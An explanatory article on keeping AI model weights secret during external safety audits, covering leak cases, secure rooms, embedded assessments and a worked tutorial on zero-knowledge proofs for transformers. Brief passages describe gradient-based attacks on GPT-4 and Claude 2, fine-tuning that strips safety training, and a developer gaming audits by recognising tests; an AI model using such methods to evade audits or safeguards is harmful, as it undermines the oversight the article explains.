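# Cryptographic protection of AI models during audits, and why it does not yet scale

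## Why audits put model weights at risk

An audit of an AI model is a structured examination by someone outside the company that built it. Auditors look for dangerous abilities, hidden flaws and weak safeguards, and governments increasingly rely on their findings. The model itself is a file of numbers, called weights, produced by training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on a large enough computer, retrain it, or remove its safeguards. The owner therefore has good reason not to hand them over, but a thorough audit has to use them in some way.

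Cryptography offers several tools for this conflict. A zero-knowledge proof lets the owner show that it did a computation correctly while revealing nothing else about the secret inputs. Homomorphic encryption lets someone compute on data without decrypting it. In multi-party computation, several parties compute a result together without showing each other their inputs. A hardware enclave, which is an engineering approach to the same problem, is a protected region of a chip that encrypts its memory and hides its contents from the machine's operator. The cryptographic tools still require too much computation to be practical for the largest models. By late 2026, zero-knowledge proofs had been applied to a model with 400 billion weights, but they took roughly 70 to 95 times the normal amount of computation. Computing on hidden data was still at least thousands of times too slow.

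### What auditors can do with deeper access

Outside auditors have mostly examined leading models the way customers use them, by sending prompts and reading answers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), the best-known argument that audits need more than this, calls the arrangement black-box access. White-box access means full access to the model's weights, activations (the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer) and gradients (how much the output would shift if one of those numbers changed slightly), plus the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further). Grey-box access covers everything in between. One form of grey-box access, called "de facto white-box" access, lets auditors run any procedure they like on the model but not copy its weights. This is roughly what both an owner and an auditor would accept, if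 somebody could guarantee it.

A model accepts far more possible inputs than anyone can try, so a finite number of queries can reveal a failure but cannot prove there are none without further assumptions. Access to the model's internals helps in several ways.

- **Attacks.** An auditor with gradients can calculate which change to an input pushes the model towards a failure, instead of guessing. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 began as gradient-based attacks on openly available models, which researchers then tried on the closed ones.
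- **Looking inside.** Suppose an auditor worries that a model panders to its users' politics. With prompts alone, the auditor can collect examples where it does not. With activations, the auditor can train a classifier to tell from the model's internal state whether the user claimed to be liberal or conservative. If no classifier can tell, that is much stronger evidence that the model will not pander in this way.
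- **Fine-tuning.** A small number of harmful training examples can undo most of a language model's safety training. An auditor who can fine-tune the model can find out what abilities lie dormant under it, which is what a thief would find out too.

Casper and colleagues concede that methods for reading a model's internals are imperfect, and that hand-written prompts are among the best attacks on language models. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit, that it works on any kind of model, that it shows how the system would behave in practice, and that it avoids some of the risks of deeper access. The two positions are compatible, since one sets a minimum and the other considers what further access would add. They leave open how much extra exposure the extra findings justify, a question that would largely disappear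 if auditors could use white-box methods without exposing the model.

### Two leaks and a guarded room

Giving outsiders a copy of a model creates a real risk that it will leak. In February 2023 Meta released its language model LLaMA for download by approved researchers. Within days the full model was on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, according to a letter to Meta from two US senators that Senator Josh Hawley's office published as *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023). The senators asked, among other things, whether Meta had considered giving researchers an API instead, an interface through which their software could send requests to the model while it stayed on Meta's servers.

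In January 2024, an anonymous user posted a leaked model with 70 billion weights that appeared to be the work of the French company Mistral. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reported the explanation of its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a compressed and watermarked copy of an old model. A watermark may help trace a leak, but it does not recover the file. Mensch suggested that the poster add an attribution and did not demand the model's removal.

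Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish, researchers at Palisade Research and the University of Oxford, use both cases to motivate a proposal in an opinion piece on the AI Alignment Forum. They note that neither leak came from an audit. Mistral had shared its model with business partners for product development. They still consider the cases comparable to audits because each involved an outsider who held a copy of the weights. The comparison seems fair as an account of how models leak, but it doesn't show how often auditors would leak them. Casper and colleagues suspect that a company's own staff may pose a greater risk of leaking know-how than auditors do, since AI developers regularly recruit from one another.

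Model owners may not be able to protect their own copies of the weights from government hackers, so another copy is a concern. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, cites a Financial Times report that puts OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 of 5 on the research institute RAND's scale for protecting weights. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, covers the same report but places them below level 3. Level 3 keeps out criminal gangs but does not reliably keep out skilled hackers who work for a government. A small audit organisation with the weights on its own servers would probably be an easier target than the owners.

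An owner could respond by giving auditors only API access. Volkov and colleagues think this would stop leaks but ruin audits. Their alternative is a secure room, or SCIF, like those used in the nuclear, aerospace and intelligence sectors, where an auditor may examine the model freely but carry no data out. Visitors hand over their phones before entering. The walls block sound and electromagnetic signals, staff search the room for devices left behind, and armed guards stand outside. The room costs money to build and maintain, and it is less convenient for auditors. Volkov and colleagues leave open whether working there would cut productivity by a fifth or by a factor of ten.

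The paper also describes a less strict option, a locked-down laptop with no USB port, printer or external display connection, which does little except log the auditor in and open a tunnel to the company's research system. Data can then leave only through the screen and keyboard, which limits how fast anyone can copy it. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each fills 140 gigabytes, and retyping it at ten characters a second, one byte per character, would take more than four centuries. A camera pointed at the screen would be much faster, so the design also includes software that watches for unusual activity and can lock the laptop remotely.

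According to the same piece, an emerging field called "deep learning cryptography" aims to solve some of the same problems as secure rooms, but how to scale it to state-of-the-art AI is an open research question. Secure rooms are simple and already exist.

Practice has since moved in their direction. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from September 2026, recommends giving independent evaluators employee-like access inside the companies, under stronger security controls than remote access allows. In November OpenAI announced a pilot with four outside organisations, and the protocols in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include a secure on-site environment. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside the company for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes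 a six-week stay. Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say the programme falls far short of the access that OpenAI had promised, so working on site evidently does not settle what an auditor may access.

Not every auditor can work on site, either. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, also prefer on-site audits, but they expect governments to resist them when the auditors are foreign, for fear of espionage. AI has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose nuclear inspectors come from about 80 countries. A method that protected the weights during remote audits would be most useful in these cases, where the parties trust each other least.

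### The auditor has secrets too

A secure room on the owner's premises protects the owner's secrets. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue that audits should also keep the auditor's tests hidden from the owner, so that privacy is mutual and covers more than the owner's weights.

Let P_M be what the model owner wants to keep private and R_E what the evaluator needs from the owner. If these sets overlap, there is a privacy problem. Let P_E be what the evaluator wants to keep private and R_M what the owner needs from the evaluator. If these overlap as well, the problem is mutual. P_M typically includes the weights, architecture, training data and details of the safeguards, and much of this is also in R_E. P_E includes the test questions and scoring method. The owner doesn't need to read these, but it does want assurance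 that the auditors stay within the agreed limits and handle secrets properly. The simplest way to get it is to watch everything the auditors do, including their tests.

Letting a model's owner see test prompts is harmful because the prompts can end up in training data. The next model may then have trained on the test, so its score no longer measures how well it handles new problems. The makers of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set and held back the fully private one because every question sent through a company's API is exposed to that company. Some developers promise certain customers that they retain no data, but Bucknall and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether outside evaluators get this promise, or whether anyone could check it. Exposure is a greater concern in tests of dangerous knowledge, since the questions themselves may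 be sensitive.

Even the scoring method can be worth hiding. Volkswagen sold cars whose software recognised an official emissions test from the steering wheel's position, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, and then changed the car's behaviour. An AI developer could cheat more easily, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system, so it could give the auditor a better-behaved version.

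A serious objection to this secrecy is that it prevents the model's owner from helping the auditors. After an early audit by ARC, the group now called METR, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that deeper access would bring many of the same benefits, and that independence is worth having auditors rediscover some of what the owner already knows. Their argument is easier to accept for test questions, where the owner's help adds little, than for fine-tuning, where the owner has spent weeks or months finding settings that work.

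Cryptography does not automatically protect both the model owner and the auditor. The zero-knowledge audit schemes that Bucknall and colleagues reviewed in 2025 all assumed that the owner sees the entire audit.

### What a model computes

Every method must protect one long calculation, and the kinds of steps in that calculation largely determine how many computing resources the method needs. Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and performs the following steps for each token.

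1. It looks up the token's vector, a list of several thousand numbers.
2. It normalizes the vector, rescaling the numbers to a standard size.
3. In the attention step, it multiplies the vector by three weight matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the query with the keys of this token and all earlier ones to get a score for each. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive shares that add up to one, and the model mixes the tokens' values in those shares. A fourth matrix transforms the mixture, and the model adds the result to the vector.
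4. In the feed-forward step, it normalizes again, multiplies by a large weight matrix, passes every resulting number through an activation function, multiplies by another matrix and adds the result to the vector.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 with fresh weights in each layer, and large models have dozens of layers or more. A last matrix then gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, softmax converts the scores to probabilities, and the software picks the next token.

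In the plain version of this design, each weight is used in about one multiplication and one addition per token. A model the size of the leaked Mistral model therefore needs about 140 billion operations per token, plus the work of computing attention scores, which grows with the length of the text.

Most of this work is matrix multiplication by fixed weights, which is linear, meaning that doubling the input doubles the output, and the output for a sum of two inputs is the sum of their outputs. Linear steps suit cryptographic protocols because these protocols mostly compute with whole numbers in a fixed range, and their basic operations are addition and multiplication.

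The nonlinear steps are difficult to compute under cryptographic protection. Softmax replaces each score s_i by exp(s_i) divided by the sum of all the exponentials. A common form of normalization divides a vector by the square root of the average of its squared entries. The simplest activation function, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, so it needs a comparison. No short formula built from additions and multiplications gives any of these exactly, so designers have to use lookup tables, approximate the curve with a polynomial, or add a special protocol for that operation. The nonlinear steps are a small part of the arithmetic on an ordinary chip, but they can take up a large part of the time under cryptographic protection.

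In attention, the model multiplies queries by keys, which both depend on the prompt. A protocol that hides the prompt therefore also has to multiply two hidden numbers, which generally takes more work than multiplying a hidden number by a known one.

Models normally store their weights as floating-point numbers, a computer's version of scientific notation, which whole-number arithmetic cannot represent directly. Most protocols therefore need quantization, which replaces floating-point numbers with integers of few bits. One picks a scale s and stores each weight w as the integer nearest to w/s. With s = 0.01, the weight 0.7312 becomes 73, which stands for 0.73. Eight bits can hold every integer from −127 to 127, so this scale covers weights between −1.27 and 1.27, with a rounding error of at most 0.005. Multiplication makes the numbers larger, so the protocol must scale them down and round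 them after each one, which adds another nonlinear step.

Engineers also quantize models to fit them onto smaller machines. The leaked Mistral copy was quantized, and people who tried it still ranked it among the best open models of the day, so quantization can preserve most of a model's ability. But it changes the model slightly, so an auditor who tests the integer version needs some evidence that it behaves like the version the owner sells.

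### Who might cheat, and who sees what

Calling a protocol secure means little without saying what kind of cheating it withstands. Cryptographers usually distinguish two kinds of adversary. A semi-honest adversary follows the protocol but tries to learn more than it should. An owner who runs the audit correctly but secretly logs the prompts is semi-honest, and so is an auditor who tries to reconstruct the weights from messages received legitimately. A malicious adversary may break the rules in any way, such as by swapping the model, sending malformed messages or stopping halfway. Volkswagen's engineers were malicious in this sense. Protocols that protect against malicious adversaries are slower, so a speed record set under semi-honest assumptions may be a poor guide to the speed of an audit in which the owner has a motive to cheat.

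The table below compares the four methods as they are usually set up for an audit in which the auditor supplies prompts and the owner supplies the model. Tlaie and Farrell describe homomorphic encryption the other way round, with the evaluator computing on the owner's encrypted weights. In the first row, a commitment is a short published fingerprint that binds the owner to one exact set of weights without revealing them. Soundness means that a false statement has only a negligible probability of passing the check. In the last row, attestation is a signed report from the chip stating exactly which software the enclave is running.

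| Method | Who runs the model | Who can see the weights | Who can see the prompts | What must be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | The owner, who also makes the proof | The owner | The owner and the auditor | The soundness of the proof system, and that the owner deploys the same weights it committed to |
| Homomorphic encryption | The owner, on encrypted prompts | The owner | The auditor | The encryption scheme, and that the owner runs the right model, since encryption alone does not prove it |
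| Multi-party computation | Owner and auditor jointly, sometimes with helper servers | The owner | The auditor | That the parties running the protocol do not collude and, in semi-honest versions, that they follow the rules |
| Hardware enclave | A protected chip, in the owner's or a third party's data centre | The owner, and the software inside the enclave | The auditor, and the software inside the enclave | The chip's maker, its attestation, the enclave's software, and whoever has physical access to the machine |

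## How a zero-knowledge proof works on a neural network

A zero-knowledge proof lets the owner (the prover) run the model on its own computers and still convince the auditor (the verifier) that the answers came from the right weights. The owner proves that y = F(W, x), meaning that the model F, with weights W, turns the prompt x into the output y. The auditor knows x, y and usually the architecture of F, but has only a commitment to W. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) adds a random seed that the owner did not choose, because language models normally pick each token partly at random, and an owner who controlled the randomness could steer the answer.

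Such a proof needs three properties. Completeness means that an honest prover with a true claim always or almost always convinces the verifier. Soundness means that a prover with realistic computing power can almost never get a false claim accepted. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) puts the chance of a false claim passing at about 3 in 10^37 for a 32-layer model. Zero knowledge means that the verifier learns nothing beyond the claim itself. Cryptographers define this precisely using a simulator, a program that is given the claim but not the weights. If the simulator can produce transcripts that nobody can tell apart from real ones, the real ones reveal nothing useful about the weights.

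*how to prove false statements part 2* (2025) notes that people sometimes use the label "ZK" for systems that are not zero-knowledge. The difference is serious in an audit of secret weights. Sable, for example, is complete and sound but not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of its proofs would leak a closed model's weights.

### One proof from start to finish

Systems differ in the details, but a typical proof goes like this.

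1. The owner quantizes the model, turning it into an exact function on integers with a fixed rule for every rounding.
2. The owner commits to the integer weights. One way is to cut them into blocks and run each block through a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string. The owner then hashes the strings in pairs, and the results in pairs again, until one string remains. This structure is a Merkle tree, and the owner publishes the last string, its root.
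3. The auditor sends a prompt, and the owner runs the integer model on it in the clear, without any encryption.
4. The owner records every intermediate value, including the attention scores and the input and output of each activation function. Cryptographers call these values, together with the secret weights, the witness.
5. For each layer, the owner proves that the output follows from the input and the committed weights.
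6. The owner links the layers by committing to the vectors that pass between them. The proof for layer 8 must start from the same commitment that the proof for layer 7 ended with, so the owner cannot splice together layers from different runs.
7. The auditor verifies the layer proofs against the published root, compares the links, and confirms that the first link matches the prompt and the last one matches the answer. This takes only the commitment, the input, the output and the proof.

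In NanoZK, each link is a hash. A layer's proof depends only on the weights and the links on either side of that layer, so many machines can prove different layers at the same time.

Quantization is also necessary because floating-point models do not always give the same result for the same input. The result can change with the order in which a chip adds numbers, and one changed token can change all the text after it. A proof requires a single correct result, so Solberg defines an integer model in which the inputs determine every step, including the choice of token. The integer model only approximates the original. On a standard set of texts, the integer version of a model with 32 billion weights gave the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. On tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, integer versions of two newer models scored within 1.7 points of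 the originals.

Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that customers don't use the integer model. In Song's alternative, the owner keeps its floating-point software unchanged, commits to the intermediate values, and proves that a random sample of steps is correct to within the rounding error that properly working hardware could produce. But at the default settings, an owner could skip almost half of the computation for every response and still pass. That may be enough to catch a company that quietly serves customers a cheaper model. For an audit, where the owner may cheat more selectively, an exact proof about the integer model looks safer, even though customers use a different model.

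A Merkle root binds the owner to its weights because changing one weight changes the hash of its block and every hash above it, and nobody knows how to find two inputs with the same hash. For a secret model, the root and all later proofs must also hide the weights. Hiding them requires extra randomness, which can run out. According to Solberg, the hiding commitment in FlashProve, a proof system from Anthropic, can serve at most 688,127 batches of proofs. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) explains that the owner can compute the weight commitment once and reuse it in later audits, but each audit needs new commitments to activations. Publishing the root early also prevents the owner from adjusting the weights after seeing the tests.

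### Checking a matrix product at a random point

Suppose the owner claims that C = AB, where A holds the token vectors, B holds weights, and each matrix is n × n. To recompute the product the ordinary way, the auditor would need the weights and would have to do n³ multiplications. The sum-check protocol reduces this work to checking a few values at random points.

The arithmetic takes place in a finite field, here the integers from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p. Results wrap around, so with p = 11 the sum of 7 and 8 is 4. Now treat a 2 × 2 matrix M as a function of its row number u and column number v, each 0 or 1. Its multilinear extension, M̃, is the only polynomial that matches M at those four points and has degree at most 1 in each variable:

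M̃(u, v) = (1 − u)(1 − v)·M₀₀ + (1 − u)v·M₀₁ + u(1 − v)·M₁₀ + uv·M₁₁

When u and v are 0 or 1, three of the terms are zero and the formula gives one entry of the matrix. But u and v can be any field elements, so the formula also gives a value at "row 3, column 5", which combines all four entries. For larger matrices, each binary digit of the row and column numbers has its own variable.

The usual rule for matrix multiplication carries over to these new points:

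C̃(r, s) = Σₖ Ã(r, k)·B̃(k, s), where k runs over the ordinary column numbers of A

Both sides are multilinear in r and s and agree at every ordinary entry, so they agree everywhere. If the owner's C is wrong in even one entry, its extension differs from the true one, and two different low-degree polynomials can agree at only a small share of the points in a large field. The auditor therefore picks r and s at random and checks the equation only there.

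Here is an example with p = 11.

| Matrix | Row 0 | Row 1 | Multilinear extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | 3, 1 | 1 + 2u + v − 3uv |
| B | 2, 1 | 3, 1 | 2 + u − v − uv |
| C = AB | 8, 3 | 9, 4 | 8 + u − 5v |

1. The auditor picks r = 3 and s = 5. From C, C̃(3, 5) = 8 + 3 − 25 = −14, which is 8 modulo 11. The owner must show that Ã(3, 0)·B̃(0, 5) + Ã(3, 1)·B̃(1, 5) equals 8.
2. The owner replaces k by a variable X and sends the polynomial g(X) = Ã(3, X)·B̃(X, 5) = (7 + 3X)(8 + 7X) = 1 + 7X + 10X².
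3. The auditor checks that g(0) + g(1) = 1 + 7 = 8.
4. To make sure that g is the right polynomial, the auditor picks another random value, X = 4, and finds g(4) = 2. The true value is Ã(3, 4)·B̃(4, 5) = 8 · 3 = 24, which is also 2 modulo 11, so the auditor accepts.

Suppose the owner changes the last entry of C from 4 to 5. The extension of this false C gains a term uv, and its value at (3, 5) becomes 1. If the owner sends the true g, its values at 0 and 1 still add up to 8 instead of 1, so the auditor rejects. The owner could instead send a doctored polynomial such as 1 + 7X + 3X², whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 1. But its value at X = 4 is 0, while Ã(3, 4)·B̃(4, 5) is still 2, so the auditor rejects this too.

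The owner could have escaped detection by luck, because the false entry has no effect if r or s is 0, and two different quadratic polynomials can agree at up to two points. With only 11 field elements, an owner who cheats as well as possible gets this false C accepted about 32% of the time. Sable draws its challenges for this step from a field of about 2^124 elements, which would reduce the chance to below 1 in 10^36.

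Wrapping around creates a different danger, because it can let a wrong number pass every check. Modulo 11, the numbers 4 and 15 are the same, so the owner could claim that the last entry of C is 15. Sable's prime is about 2^31, only about four times the 2^29 that a sum of 2^15 products of 8-bit integers can reach. Solberg therefore attaches bounds to every equation so that neither side can wrap around. Some earlier systems use much larger primes that can hold any intermediate value, but their arithmetic is slower.

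In step 4 the auditor needed Ã(3, 4) and B̃(4, 5). In *SafetyNets* (2017), which applied the same identity to neural networks on an untrusted cloud, the verifier had the weights and could compute the B̃ value itself. An auditor without the weights asks the owner for B̃(4, 5) and a proof that it matches the commitment. A commitment that allows such a proof is called a polynomial commitment. Ã(3, 4) depends on activations from the previous layer, so its value becomes the claim to prove about that layer. Sable works backwards through the model, from the answer to the prompt. The claim about C̃(3, 5) likewise comes from the next layer, so the owner never has to send C.

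Even when the owner sends the correct g, the auditor learns something about A and B. *A Zero Knowledge Sumcheck and its Applications* (2017) points out that the plain protocol reveals partial sums, which can carry a lot of information. The owner can prevent this by committing to a random polynomial beforehand and running the protocol on a random mixture of that polynomial and the real one. Plain sum-check also does not give short proofs for statements with large secret inputs, but ZKProof (2020) describes how researchers combined it with commitments to get short proofs and zero knowledge.

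### Why checking is cheaper than recomputing

A general-purpose proof system turns a computation into a circuit, where every multiplication becomes an equation the prover has to account for. Multiplying two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices produces about a billion equations. In sum-check, once the auditor has chosen r and s, the owner can collapse A into a single row and B into a single column in about n² steps, which leaves a sum of only n terms. Each round of the protocol replaces one binary digit of k with a random field element and halves the number of terms, so 1,024 terms take ten rounds.

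Georgetown University's *Lecture 5* reports that multiplying matrices of this size in the ordinary way took 2.17 seconds, proving the result took another 0.03 seconds, and verifying it took 0.09 seconds. *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation* (2013), which presents this protocol, also describes a proof that goes through the multiplication circuit. The prover's time in that proof grows with n³.

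The reduction in equations depends on how many tokens the owner proves at once. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) uses a related random check inside a circuit, for an adapted version of DeepSeek-V3. For the product of an a × n matrix and an n × b matrix, the check reduces the number of equations from about anb to about an + nb. With 1,000 tokens and an 8,000 × 8,000 weight matrix, the number falls from 64 billion to 72 million. With a single token, the check does not reduce the number, because both counts are about 64 million.

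The saving is still possible for text, even though models generate it one token at a time. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) certifies the finished output sequence instead of repeating its generation step by step. The owner first generates the whole answer in the normal way. A transformer can then process all its tokens together, and the proof establishes that each was the correct next token given the text before it.

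### Lookup tables for the nonlinear steps

Finite fields have no useful notion of size. Modulo 11, −2 and 9 are the same number, so ReLU needs a convention about which field elements count as negative. Softmax needs division, but division in a finite field doesn't produce fractions such as 0.5. Modulo 11, one half is 6, because 2 · 6 = 12 ≡ 1.

One solution is for the owner to split each number into bits, as *Towards Secure and Private AI* (2024) describes for ReLU. The owner proves that every bit b is 0 or 1, by showing that b(1 − b) = 0, and that the bits add up to the original number. The sign then follows from the bits. This method is exact, but it adds several equations for every bit of every activation.

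Most recent systems use lookup arguments instead. Both sides agree on a table of every valid input-output pair, and the owner proves that each pair it used appears in the table. The tables in NanoZK cover 16-bit inputs, so each has 65,536 rows.

A method called LogUp does this with fractions. Suppose the owner applied ReLU to 3, −2 and 3, which gives the pairs (3, 3), (−2, 0) and (3, 3). The auditor supplies a random number α that turns each pair (x, y) into a single number x + αy. Let a be the number for (3, 3) and b the number for (−2, 0). The owner commits to how often it used each row of the table, here twice for a, once for b and never for the others. The auditor then picks a random z, and the owner proves that

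1/(z − a) + 1/(z − b) + 1/(z − a) = 2/(z − a) + 1/(z − b)

The left side has one fraction for each lookup, and the right side has one for each row of the table, multiplied by that row's count. If the owner had claimed that ReLU turns −2 into 1, the left side would include a fraction that matches no row of the table, so the two sides would almost certainly differ. The owner can prove both of these long sums with sum-check.

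Here too the arithmetic can wrap around. Modulo 11, eleven copies of the same fraction add up to zero, so a false pair would go unnoticed if the owner used it exactly eleven times. Sable's prime is about two billion, but running 16,384 tokens through a model with 32 billion weights takes about 700 billion lookups. Solberg therefore splits the lookups into chunks of at most about a billion.

For softmax, NanoZK looks up each exponential in a table and adds the results. The owner then supplies the quotient, and the proof checks it by multiplication. Normalization requires a square root, which Wang's DeepSeek system similarly checks by squaring. If Q is the average squared entry of a vector, the owner supplies a whole number R and proves that R² ≤ Q + 1 < (R + 1)². When Q is 50, only R = 7 passes. In NanoZK's tests on small language models, the lookup tables changed perplexity, a standard measure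 of how well a model predicts text, by less than 0.0001.

Proofs for whole models take tens of times as long as the normal computation, even though proving a matrix product adds only 0.03 seconds to 2.17. This is partly because the lecture's baseline is slow. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that AI chips are built to multiply 8-bit and 16-bit numbers very quickly, whereas provers work with field elements of 31 to 256 bits and have barely used the chips' fastest circuits. The other reason is the witness. The owner must account for every activation and lookup, then commit to this data by encoding and hashing it or through other compute-intensive processing. In Sable's 16,384-token example, the owner commits to about 600 billion field elements, nearly twenty for each weight in the model. Xia and colleagues also measured proofs of fine-tuning and found that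 the work of opening the fixed weight commitments stayed nearly constant between 64 and 2,048 tokens, while the work on intermediate values grew.

### Replacing the auditor's random numbers with a hash

In the protocol so far, the auditor sends random numbers, called challenges, while the owner builds the proof. Both have to be online, and an outsider has no reason to trust the transcript, since the two could have agreed on the challenges beforehand. The Fiat–Shamir transform removes this interaction by having the owner compute each challenge as a hash of everything that came before it. *VeriLoRA* (2025), a system for proving fine-tuning, hashes all earlier commitments and public messages. Anyone can later recompute the hashes and check the proof.

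This works only if the owner has to fix its messages before it can learn the challenge. In the 2 × 2 example, an owner who knew in advance that X would be 4 could have defended the false C by sending 8 + 8X + 10X². Modulo 11, this polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to 1, as the false claim requires, and its value at 4 is 2, as the last check requires.

Security proofs for the transform usually treat the hash function as if it were truly random. But a real hash function is a public program that anyone can run, and Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025), in *How to Prove False Statements*, exploited this to attack systems based on GKR, a protocol that chains sum-checks through the layers of a circuit and underlies several provers for neural networks. The attacker designs a circuit that contains a copy of the hash function. While the circuit runs, it calculates the challenge that the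 transform will produce and adjusts its output so that the true result and the false claim agree at that point, which lets the proof pass. Switching to a stronger hash function does not help by itself, because the attacker can build that one into the circuit too.

The attacker must control the circuit, and the circuit must be able to compute the hash. The blog post *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* calls such conditions "highly contrived" and does not expect practical attacks. *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation* (Arnon and Yogev, 2025) calls the result "particularly alarming" because blockchain networks already rely on proofs of this family. In an audit, the risk depends largely on who writes the circuit. If the auditor insists on a standard transformer, the owner has little room to hide a hash function in it. The owner still chooses the weights, and a large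 enough network with suitable weights can in principle compute a hash. The published attack does not attempt this, as it targets general circuits.

*How to prove more false statements* (Fenzi, 2026) extends the attack to systems in which a program generates the equations to prove, including variants of the proof systems Spartan and Aurora. This is relevant to audits because some tools automatically compile a model file into a circuit. Fenzi also proves that a simple repair works for this class of systems, which is to derive the first challenge from the generated equations instead of from the program.

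Khovratovich and colleagues suggested preventing the original attack by limiting circuits so that they cannot compute the hash. Arnon and Yogev consider this impractical, because hash functions are simple by design and useful circuits are large. They propose making the challenge harder to compute instead. The prover hashes its messages to get a puzzle, solves it, and hashes the messages again with the solution to get the challenge. If solving the puzzle takes more work than the whole circuit can do, the circuit cannot predict the challenge. The verifier only has to check the solution. Their security proof covers protocols with three messages and leaves longer ones, such as sum-check, for future work. An auditor can also avoid Fiat–Shamir by staying online and choosing the challenges. The proof then convinces only that auditor, and the protocol must keep the weights hidden even if the auditor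 chooses the challenges dishonestly.

Ordinary programming errors are probably the more immediate risk. In *Unfaithful claims*, Sheoran and Wik found the same kind of mistake in six proof systems: Jolt, Nexus, Cairo-M, Ceno, Expander and Binius64. Each system generates its challenges from a hash that omits some value affecting the final check. An attacker can therefore compute the challenges first, then solve for a value that makes the check pass. This let the researchers "prove" that Fermat's Last Theorem has a counterexample. The developers fixed the errors between October 2025 and March 2026. *Jolt Atlas* (2026) adapts Jolt's approach to neural networks. Computer-checked proofs help prevent such errors only where they cover the code. Anthropic proved FlashProve's protocol correct in the proof language Lean, but only tested the programs that implement it.

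### The owner still sees the tests

A zero-knowledge proof protects the owner's weights but does not hide the auditor's tests from the owner. The owner needs the prompt in readable form to run the model and every intermediate value to build the proof. Wang states that NanoZK hides weights and activations from auditors but leaves the prompt as visible to the provider as in any ordinary cloud service. The proof can hide the prompt from third parties, so an owner and an auditor could publish a verifiable result without publishing the prompt. But hiding the prompt from the owner requires homomorphic encryption or multi-party computation.

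The owner can also recognise when it is being tested. Volkswagen's cars switched to lower emissions during tests, but a model's owner cannot swap in better-behaved weights for an audit, because the proof would fail against the commitment. This protects the public only if customers also get proofs against the same commitment, since the owner could otherwise pass the audit with one model and sell another.

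## How large a model can be proved

Between 2021 and 2026, proofs of inference went from image classifiers to a language model with 400 billion weights. The prover's work depends on the total number of weights, how many of them each token uses, how long the text is, and whether the proof has to hide the weights. Published systems differ in all of these, so their reported proving times are hard to compare.

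### From image classifiers to 32 billion weights

zkCNN, from 2021, used sum-check to prove convolutions, the main operation in many image classifiers. zkLLM applied sum-check to language models in 2024 and proved models with up to 13 billion weights in under fifteen minutes. According to Solberg, its largest run took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 GPU for 2,048 tokens, after 986 seconds spent on a one-time commitment to the weights.

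*TopLoc* (2025), which proposes a check that requires less computation and is based on fingerprints of a model's activations, gives a far more pessimistic estimate of about 23 days to prove a 2,000-token reply and 18 days to check it. These figures are almost exactly 2,000 times zkLLM's one-time commitment (986 seconds) and its proving time (803 seconds). *TopLoc* therefore seems to use the first as the time to prove a single token and the second as the time to check it. An owner who first generates the reply and then proves all its tokens in one pass would need closer to a quarter of an hour.

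Several other systems worked on smaller models. zkGPT proved GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, in about 22 seconds on an ordinary 16-core processor. NanoZK, which proves a model layer by layer, is notable mainly for how quickly its proofs can be checked. *Verifiable AI Inference* (dcolley, 2026) lists 24 milliseconds per layer, which would be under a second for a 32-layer model. DeepProve, by Gailly and colleagues, proves about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Google's Gemma 3. Its proofs cover the whole model, from the token embeddings to the choice of the next token.

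In August 2026 the start-up Attestable announced $20 million in seed funding and wrote that it had solved a problem others considered impossible. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reviews the published benchmarks, which Attestable ran with Gemma 4 31B on a single Nvidia H100 GPU and calls alpha results. Attestable describes the 16,000-token window and the use of integers for matrix multiplications as temporary limitations. As of August it had not disclosed its proof system, so outsiders could not assess whether its proofs are sound or how well they hide the weights.

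Sable, whose code is public, reached about the same size in November. Solberg used it to prove 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one Nvidia RTX PRO 6000, a GPU with 96 gigabytes of memory. Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per weight and token. Part of the speedup comes from a newer GPU with 3.5 times as many cores, and Sable also saves time by not hiding the weights.

The witness for 16,384 tokens fits neither on the GPU nor in the host computer's memory, so Sable works through the model one layer at a time and recomputes intermediate values instead of storing them. One sequence of 16,384 tokens took 398 seconds, while four separate sequences of 4,096 tokens took 253 seconds in total. The number of tokens is the same, but the long sequence has four times as many attention scores. A sequence of 32,000 tokens exhausted the GPU's memory. Auditors who test AI agents often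 work with long transcripts, so text length may become a problem for them before the number of weights does.

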